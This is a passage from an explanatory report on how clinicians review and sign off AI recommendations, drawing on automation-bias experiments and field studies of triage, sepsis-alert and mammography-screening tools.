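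Many experiments can't reveal this pattern. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, as noted in its limitations section. When all the advice is correct, following it is always accurate, so a display that persuaded people to accept any advice would appear to improve accuracy. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, an earlier version of the February 2026 review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

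Sign-off depends more on detecting wrong recommendations than on the other three outcomes. A human check adds safety only when the nurse rejects a wrong recommendation, because accepting a right one doesn't change the patient's triage. The evidence that explanations help people detect errors is weak. Heat maps did little to expose a biased model, radiologists matched the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it, and lay people did worst with the most fluent explanations.

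## Experiments on review and sign-off

Researchers test how often clinicians reject wrong recommendations by planting errors in the advice and counting how many the clinicians accept. Clinicians often accept around half, but the share depends on the task, the reviewers and how the advice reaches them.

### What a planted error costs

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

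Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, at 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 in the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been even larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

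In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) directly tested sign-off, a simpler task than diagnosis, with 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 invented cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected each one. The AI was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

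They did this although they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but apparently not so much less that they pressed "reject". The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so acceptance among the answers given was probably slightly higher. Nurses don't usually make diagnoses, though, and judging an acuity level is a more familiar task for a triage nurse.

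### Training and experience

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The course did not fully protect them from the models' errors, and whether it helped at all is unknown because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

The same team then tested an on-screen warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 similarly trained doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The ratings were averages from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval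 1.4 to 13.9).

Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gives a second opinion by flagging the particular cases that deserve suspicion, which a course can't do. The trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to detect than a mistake they would all make.

Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table uses the review's figures to show the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

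| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, also found losses, but much smaller ones. Wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 points on average and students' by 9.6, while correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall. A hospital that has its senior nurses review recommendations should therefore expect them to miss fewer errors than less experienced staff would, but still many.

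### Judging before the advice appears

A popular remedy is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% for each subsequent ten. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own, while the other half saw the AI's answer first.

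In the last block all the advice was wrong and only two answers were possible, so a correct answer meant rejecting the advice. Participants who had seen the AI's answer first did so 64.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for those who had judged for themselves first. The unaided answers of those who judged first had stayed about as accurate as before, so they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Their confidence in their own hearing also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked about changes in the system. With 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it helps.

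In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared reading an AI's analysis before answering with reading it afterwards, using 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss cases with them. Doctors who read the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The difference between the final scores could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of reading the analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who read the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

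This trial can't show which order catches more errors. The AI alone scored 87%, higher than either group, and the researchers planted no mistakes in its advice. When advice is that good, whatever makes doctors follow it will raise their scores. In the group that answered first, revising after the AI's opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

A recorded first judgement is still useful because it shows when the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment was about 7%, and the researchers cite rates of 6% to 11% from earlier work in other specialties. These figures are far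 below one half because they exclude cases the expert would have got wrong anyway.

### Little time, few errors and no written reason

Rosbach and colleagues also imposed a time limit on half of the images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. The AI's estimate also had more influence on the expert's final estimate, though still slightly less than the expert's own first estimate. The equivalent at triage would be a nurse changing a patient's triage level by two instead of one after bad advice.

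The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and those in the trial by Everett and colleagues took more than ten. Both are at least twice the time a triage nurse has for a whole assessment. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, the software has replaced the clinician's decision rather than supported it. By that standard, a few seconds at the triage desk are enough to check the tool's inputs against the patient, but not to assess its reasoning.

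Most of these experiments also contain far more errors than a decent tool would make. Half of the advice given to the affected doctors in Pakistan was wrong, as was slightly over half of the advice given to the nurses in the online study. When errors are rare, reviewers have less reason to look for them. None of these experiments tested this directly by planting the same errors at a high and a low rate.

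In the first block of heart sounds, only one recommendation in ten was wrong. Participants classified 81.5% of the recordings correctly but would have reached 90% by accepting all the advice, so human review made the result worse. On average, they rejected nearly two of the nine correct recommendations if everyone caught the one error, or about one if nobody did. A safety check on a reliable tool therefore has to be judged partly by how much correct advice reviewers reject.

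Many proposals for sign-off require the clinician to write down a reason, but none of these experiments compared clinicians who had to do so with clinicians who didn't. The nearest evidence comes from the Pakistani trial, where every doctor had to state reasons because graders scored the evidence each gave for and against a diagnosis. Wrong advice still harmed their performance, though the harm might have been greater if they hadn't had to give reasons. Requiring a reason only for an override makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so a nurse with patients waiting may well agree to avoid the typing.

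### Knowing who made the first reading

Reviewers don't always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers in total. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist then confirmed, dismissed or added marks. The researchers randomized whether the radiologist or the AI read first and whether the second reader knew which it was.

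When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI. Second readers were therefore more willing to correct the AI than a colleague. They also corrected errors more often when they knew who had read first, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they didn't know.

The study's full results, which count each breast separately for each of the four second readers, also show which errors the second readers caught.

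| First reading | Number | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Dismissed it in 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | Added a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

A second reader can examine the mark left by a false alarm, but a missed cancer leaves no mark to examine. Triage has the same problem, because a missing flag doesn't prompt the nurse to look again. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, warns that scans the AI hasn't flagged may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer, because radiologists may search them less thoroughly. Sign-off would then be weakest at catching under-triage, the error that matters most.

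Scepticism also had a downside, as the AI had found all 13 of the dismissed cancers. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the AI raised more false alarms and the extra corrections didn't make up for them.

The second readers had advantages that most users of a triage tool lack. They had practised on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about coarse calcium deposits, which were the easiest errors to recognise, but only 21% of those about benign masses. With so many cancers in the sample, they were probably also more alert than they would be in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

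### When disagreement goes on the record

Keeping an explanation log may change the decisions it records. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In the first session they had no AI. In the other three they saw results presented as an AI's, but the researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. The researchers told the radiologists either that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file or that it would delete it. In one session the results also included a box around the suspicious area.

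| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The AI's errors accounted for most of the decline in radiologists' accuracy, whether or not its result was kept in the patient's file. Radiologists made somewhat more errors when the result was kept. The increase in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the increase in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13). In *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2023), Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that a radiologist may have been right in 100 earlier disagreements with the AI, but "that one time is now in the patient’s file".

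The experiment was very small, analysing five radiologists at one hospital after excluding a sixth who had seen through the cover story and hadn't noticed whether the results were kept. The five radiologists each saw eight false "abnormal" results, for a total of 40 readings, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings. The effect might have been larger if they had faced a real lawsuit. Bernstein has since turned to the related question of how jurors judge radiologists who use AI (AJMC, 2026), but the effect on readers still needs a larger test.

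If this effect is real, it complicates the common remedy of making users more accountable, which Janhonen and colleagues suggest can reduce complacency. A record that exposes only clinicians who wrongly disagreed with the AI makes it safer for them to agree. In AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from the European Congress of Radiology, the radiologist Hugh Harvey describes a better use of the same record, looking for disagreement across a whole department. If the department keeps disagreeing with an AI, the AI is probably at fault, and no single disagreement matters much.

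### Adapting the advice

In the experiments described so far, clinicians could only follow the advice or reject it, but doctors treating a patient often do something in between. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 228 American critical care physicians and six complex sepsis cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five specialists had already rated every option, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

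The advice came from a model that looks up similar past patients and compares how many died under each treatment. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. Physicians received the model's advice in one of three formats, except for one randomly selected decision, which they made without advice.

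| Advice | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, which shows that poor advice need not reduce specialists' performance to its own level. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They did 9.2 points better than unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI improved anyone's decisions.

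The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians' independence, but the opposite happened. Some participants were frustrated by getting several conflicting options, and 23 of those shown what to avoid said they would rather be shown what to do. A single recommendation is quick to read, which may leave physicians more attention for the patient. Lists also did badly in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

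Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the success of the single recommendation to what they call advice adaptation, in which physicians adjust their decision in response to the advice without fully accepting it. For example, a physician who had planned to give no fluid might give half a litre after the model recommends more than a litre and no vasopressor. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment neighbouring the recommended one in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09). When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without AI. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than more distant ones.

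The pattern is promising, but the researchers looked for it only after collecting the data, and they tested only six cases. If the best treatment happened to lie one step from the poor recommendation in most of them, even a habit of compromising with the AI would have looked like good judgement. The physicians also chose exactly what the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with the 8.0% that matched by chance without AI, and did so about as often when the recommendation was poor as when it was good. Nearly four in five rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, so less specialised staff may adapt advice less well.

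Triage levels leave less room for a compromise. If the tool puts the breathless woman at level 2 and the nurse puts her at level 3, there is no level in between. But the recommendation may still lead the nurse to repeat the woman's vital signs in 15 minutes while keeping her at level 3. A form that offers only "accept" and "override" would record this as a plain rejection.

### When the AI has already seen the clinician's answer

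Agreement between a nurse and a tool is reassuring if they reached the same answer separately, but a language model's answer may not be separate if the nurse has already typed in her own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't been given the doctor's answers.

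Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of clinician input on eight models, in 21 configurations, using 61 published hospital cases. Each model analysed a case alone and then again after reading a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps. The share of runs in which model and clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Good input raised the models' chance of listing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the input contained that diagnosis. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

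When a tool repeats some of a nurse's answers, their agreement is less likely to be correct. Suppose a nurse and a tool each decide whether 100 patients need priority, and each is right for 80 of them. If their errors are unrelated, both are right for 64 patients and both are wrong for 4, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the tool instead repeats the nurse's answer for half of the patients and judges the rest independently, they agree on 84 patients and are right for 72 of those, or 86%. If the tool always repeats her answer, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, the same as the nurse alone.

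Tools other than chatbots can also echo the clinician's judgement. The Mayo Clinic's admission model, for example, relied most on the nurse's own triage level. A department that wants the nurse to judge first should therefore withhold her judgement from the tool until the tool has produced its own. Lopez and colleagues found another partial remedy. In three of the models, stating that the clinician was unsure restored accuracy lost to misleading input.

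### Conditions for a real check at triage

Review worked best when clinicians had good evidence of their own and some warning of where the advice was likely to fail. The mammogram readers had the image and a summary of the AI's usual mistakes, the sepsis specialists had a full case and years of experience, and the doctors shown traffic-light indicators knew which suggestions to doubt. Asking people to make their own judgment first did not help as much. A triage department could create similar conditions fairly easily by showing a single recommendation with its inputs, teaching nurses the tool's known errors and flagging the cases where it is least reliable.

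It is unknown whether these measures would work at a triage desk. Participants in these experiments read cases or images. A triage nurse can get more information by examining the patient, but she also has a queue and frequent interruptions. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the protocol for a study of AI at triage, notes that research has often focused on the triage system and overlooked the biases of the person using it. Three conditions in particular need testing with working triage nurses: errors that occur once in a long shift, a required reason for each override, and a permanent record of who disagreed. All three are ordinary features of sign-off, and the last two could make a nurse less willing to override the AI.

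## Triage tools in use: what clinicians accept and what follows

The experiments on sign-off lacked working clinicians, real queues and errors at their natural rate. Hospitals and call centres that already use AI have all three, but their records rarely show what the clinician would have decided without the tool.

### A recommended level for every patient

The acuity tool whose rating of the breathless woman differed from the nurse's works like a real one, TriageGO, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022), one of the researchers, Scott Levin, co-founded the company Stocastic in 2017, and the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter later bought both the company and the tool. By late 2022, three Johns Hopkins emergency departments were using it, as were hospitals in Florida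 and Connecticut.

TriageGO shows the nurse a recommended triage level and a one-sentence explanation based on SHAP values. The nurse then records whether she agrees and assigns the level she thinks is right. Because she sees the recommendation before choosing a level, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the tool changed her mind.

Taylor and colleagues published the main evaluation in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They studied 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system, comparing the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after. The departments adopted it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The shares below come from counts that Levin and colleagues later reported.

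| Level assigned by the nurse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

About 10,500 more patients went to levels 4 and 5 than would have if the nurses had kept to the earlier proportions. The main effect was therefore to move patients to less urgent levels, which is riskier than moving them up when the tool is wrong.

Part of the shift probably comes from a change in how the levels are defined. The Emergency Severity Index separates levels 3 to 5 by the resources a patient will need, while TriageGO separates them by the probability of admission. TriageGO can therefore assign level 4 to a patient who is level 3 on the index but almost certain to go home, so the nurses who had chosen level 3 weren't necessarily wrong. Johns Hopkins saw a similar shift in its first year with the tool, when level 3 assignments fell by 17% and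 assignments to levels 4 and 5 rose by 56%. Levin said in Fierce Healthcare's *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours* that nurses there typically agreed with the tool and "don't do ESI anymore".

The more important result is that nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length. They also placed a smaller share of all patients at levels 1 and 2, so they hadn't simply become more cautious. High-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

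Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who often agreed with the tool with nurses who seldom did. The first group generally performed better than the AI alone, and the second always performed worse. A nurse's triage levels differ from the tool's only where she overrides it, so her overrides account for the whole difference in performance. Overrides by nurses who often agreed with the tool therefore generally improved triage overall, while nurses who seldom agreed would have done better, by the study's measures, if they had accepted every recommendation.

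This is some of the best field evidence that sign-off can improve on the tool alone. If every nurse in the high-agreement group had clicked "accept" without thinking, the group would have matched the tool rather than beaten it. But the result doesn't show that agreeing with the tool made anyone a better nurse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement group may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, and so known when the tool was right. A group average can also hide a few nurses who never checked the tool's output.

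### What the TriageGO study cannot show

Each department was compared with itself before and after the tool was introduced, so anything else that changed in the same months can look like an effect of the tool. The first department started in May 2021, so its "before" period included a pandemic winter and its "after" period a summer. Statistical adjustment corrects only for measured differences. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining confounding would affect their estimates of the tool's value.

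The study also can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because nurses saw it together with the recommended level. The level alone might have worked as well, or better. In the Vienna experiment, giving reasons barely changed how far doctors followed an estimate, so a large effect from the explanation is doubtful. Turning off the explanation in one department for a few months would have been a simple way to test this.

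The researchers also did not establish whether patients had better outcomes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports deaths, but for a different product. The study divided 18,000 adults at one hospital between an AI-supported system and two conventional scales, and found that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester Triage System. That would be a remarkably large effect for a change in the order in which patients are seen, and the paper reports that it could not firmly establish causation.

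People with a stake in TriageGO have produced much of the evidence for it. Levin (2026) discloses that he, Jeremiah Hinson and Johns Hopkins are entitled to royalties from the technology, and that he and Hinson work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which also owns Beckman Coulter. Taylor has research funding from Beckman Coulter. Hinson and Taylor both co-authored the *NEJM AI* study. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a team without them should try to replicate the results.

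Hospitals have a financial interest too. The three departments handled 9.6% more visits after the change, and Levin and colleagues estimate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how costs are counted. Much of the gain in speed comes from sending low-acuity patients to faster areas of the department. A manager who watches those figures may not welcome a nurse who keeps overriding downgrades, even if the overrides are correct.

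### Alerts that came first and changed little

In Copenhagen, the dispatchers who answer emergency medical calls and decide what help to send are nurses and paramedics. From September 2018 to December 2019, a machine learning model analyzed calls as they happened and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether alerts from the model helped dispatchers recognize cardiac arrests. When the model detected a possible arrest, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The analysis covers the 654 calls that were confirmed as cardiac arrests and met the trial's other conditions.

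| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for CPR | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Chance could explain all of these differences. But the model raised its alert after about 1.4 minutes, roughly 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

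The result was disappointing partly because there was little room for improvement. The trial counted only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10 percentage points, but recognition could rise by at most 9.5.

The alerts were also usually wrong. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to the group with visible alerts, 2,122 (82%) were false alarms. A dispatcher who has seen that most alerts are false has good reason to ask the caller another question or two before acting, which takes about 20 seconds and could use up the model's entire head start.

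The instructions let dispatchers either ignore an alert or immediately send both an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. A prompt to ask whether the patient was breathing normally would have allowed a much smaller, more proportionate response. The tool also didn't explain its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, so dispatchers couldn't tell which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. A short quotation from the call might have made checking quicker, although the trial didn't test that. Blomberg and colleagues regretted not training the dispatchers more.

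If the dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest, which would have increased emergency dispatches by 2.7%. Many services would accept that increase, because a patient in cardiac arrest needs CPR within minutes. Waiting for confirmation was reasonable in each case, but together these decisions cancelled the benefit of a model that was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests.

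The trial is now several years old, and newer models should recognize callers' speech more accurately. That would reduce false alarms, but an alert can still save time only if the dispatcher acts on it before working out the answer alone.

### Alerts that clinicians answered

Clinicians responded far more readily to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitors hospital patients for sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system issued 31,591 alerts over two years at five American hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Of the alerts they evaluated, they confirmed sepsis in 38% and judged the rest not to be sepsis. Henry and colleagues say that most comparable systems either get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff.

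Interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals help explain the difference. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed the system checked readings against fixed limits. They didn't think knowing its logic for a particular patient would change their decision, and they had little time to look at its list of influential factors. They trusted it because they had watched it work on many patients, colleagues recommended it, and they could question the developers and ask for changes.

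The timing of the alerts mattered too. At the clinicians' request, the developers delayed TREWS alerts until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor who went to the bedside could usually find something to confirm or rule out. The hospital gave up some warning time for alerts that staff could verify. In Copenhagen, the alert was useful only if the dispatcher trusted it before there was anything to verify. Sepsis also develops over hours, which leaves time for an examination that a dispatcher can't do by phone.

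The main outcome study of TREWS followed patients whose sepsis alert came before they had received antibiotics, 6,877 of the 590,736 monitored (HealthDay, 2022). The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not.

However, researchers did not assign anyone to a prompt or late response, so promptness may partly be a marker of good care. A doctor on a quiet shift might answer the alert in ten minutes and also examine the patient sooner, while a doctor with three emergencies does neither. The effect of the quiet shift would then look like an effect of the alert. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the comparison can't show how they would have fared at a hospital without TREWS. The study also has a commercial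 tie, since the affiliations listed by Henry and colleagues include Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI.

Later evidence on sepsis alerts is mixed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to an alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those without it. The trial provides stronger evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can speed up treatment, though it covered a single hospital.

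The widely used Epic Sepsis Model has done much worse. An independent evaluation found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, adds that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. He also writes that the model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but that this fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from tests and treatments that doctors had already started, so its alerts will often match a doctor's judgment, but only because they are based on what she already suspected.

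Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to the clinicians who helped design it. Their involvement may well have mattered, but he acknowledges that the two systems differ in several other ways. The simplest explanation for the 13% is that staff had learned that the alerts were rarely right.

### Less time on scans tagged normal

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and a consensus conference considers any scan that either of them finds suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites that introduced AI software from the company Vara, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers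 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests.

The software tags the least suspicious scans "normal" in the worklist, and in this study it tagged more than half of all scans this way. It also has what the maker calls a safety net. If a radiologist reads a highly suspicious scan as clear, the software displays a warning and marks the area, and the radiologist then decides whether to change the assessment.

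Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds on one with a safety-net alert. The software also had a list of only the normal-tagged scans, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another.

Reading scans that the AI tagged normal faster than the rest can be sensible. In the AI group, radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 scans tagged normal and one per 64 other scans, so a radiologist with limited time should spend more of it on the other scans. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

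The same data also allow a less comfortable comparison of what radiologists found in scans that the AI classified as normal, because the software analysed every woman's scans, including those that both radiologists read without it.

| Scans the AI considered normal | Read with the AI software | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
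| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these scans, but would have found about 36 at the rate achieved without the software. The missing 16 could be cancers they passed over because of the tag. However, the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap. Radiologists also chose which software to use, sometimes after seeing the tag. If some switched to the ordinary software when a scan looked doubtful, that alone would have moved cancers into the right-hand column. When using the AI, radiologists sent just as many of these scans to a conference as they did without it, which doesn't suggest they had stopped looking. But for most women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the other may have kept the referrals up.

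The reading times could reflect either an efficient use of attention or a partial lapse in it, and the study can't show which is right. Even if attention did lapse, the tool did more good than harm, because the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The balance of good and harm would be different at a site where both radiologists hurried through all the scans tagged normal and nobody else checked them.

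Radiologists saw the safety-net warning 2,233 times. They accepted it 1,077 times (48%), and 19% of the accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. They rejected it the other 1,156 times. Nobody yet knew how many of those women had cancer, because women whose scans stay classed as clear don't get the follow-up tests needed to find out. If rejected warnings had been right as often as accepted ones, about 220 of those women would have had cancer. The true number is probably much lower, since radiologists presumably rejected the least convincing warnings. It can only be determined from later screening rounds and cancers found between them, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine after two to three years.

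Records of overrides generally don't show whether the rejected warnings were right. Accepting a warning leads to tests that check it, but rejecting one usually ends the inquiry. A hospital that counts only confirmed cancers will therefore learn almost nothing about the warnings its staff dismissed.

### Why a high acceptance rate is ambiguous

The field data contain several figures that somebody might call an acceptance rate.

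| Tool | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian triage software | Computed levels that nurses left unchanged | 91.5% |
| TREWS | Evaluated sepsis alerts that clinicians confirmed | 38% |
| Epic Sepsis Model, one health system | Alerts that staff acknowledged | 13% |
| German safety net | Warnings accepted after the radiologist had read the scan as clear | 48% |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because the Canadian one includes every patient, most of whom are easy to place, while the German one includes only cases in which the radiologist and the software had already disagreed. Two triage products in the same hospital could have different acceptance rates for this reason alone. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes KATE, a tool that UMass Memorial Health introduced in 2023 and that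 alerts the nurse when a different level may suit the patient better. TriageGO makes a recommendation for every patient. The same nurse, using the same judgement, would accept a much smaller share of KATE's alerts than of TriageGO's recommendations.

Some published figures measure how often a tool's advice matches a clinician's separate judgement, not whether clinicians accept that advice. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), for example, cites an evaluation in which the advice of patient-facing triage tools matched clinicians' decisions for 62% of emergency patients.

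Even when two hospitals count the same thing, the rate combines three quantities:

$$\text{acceptance rate}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

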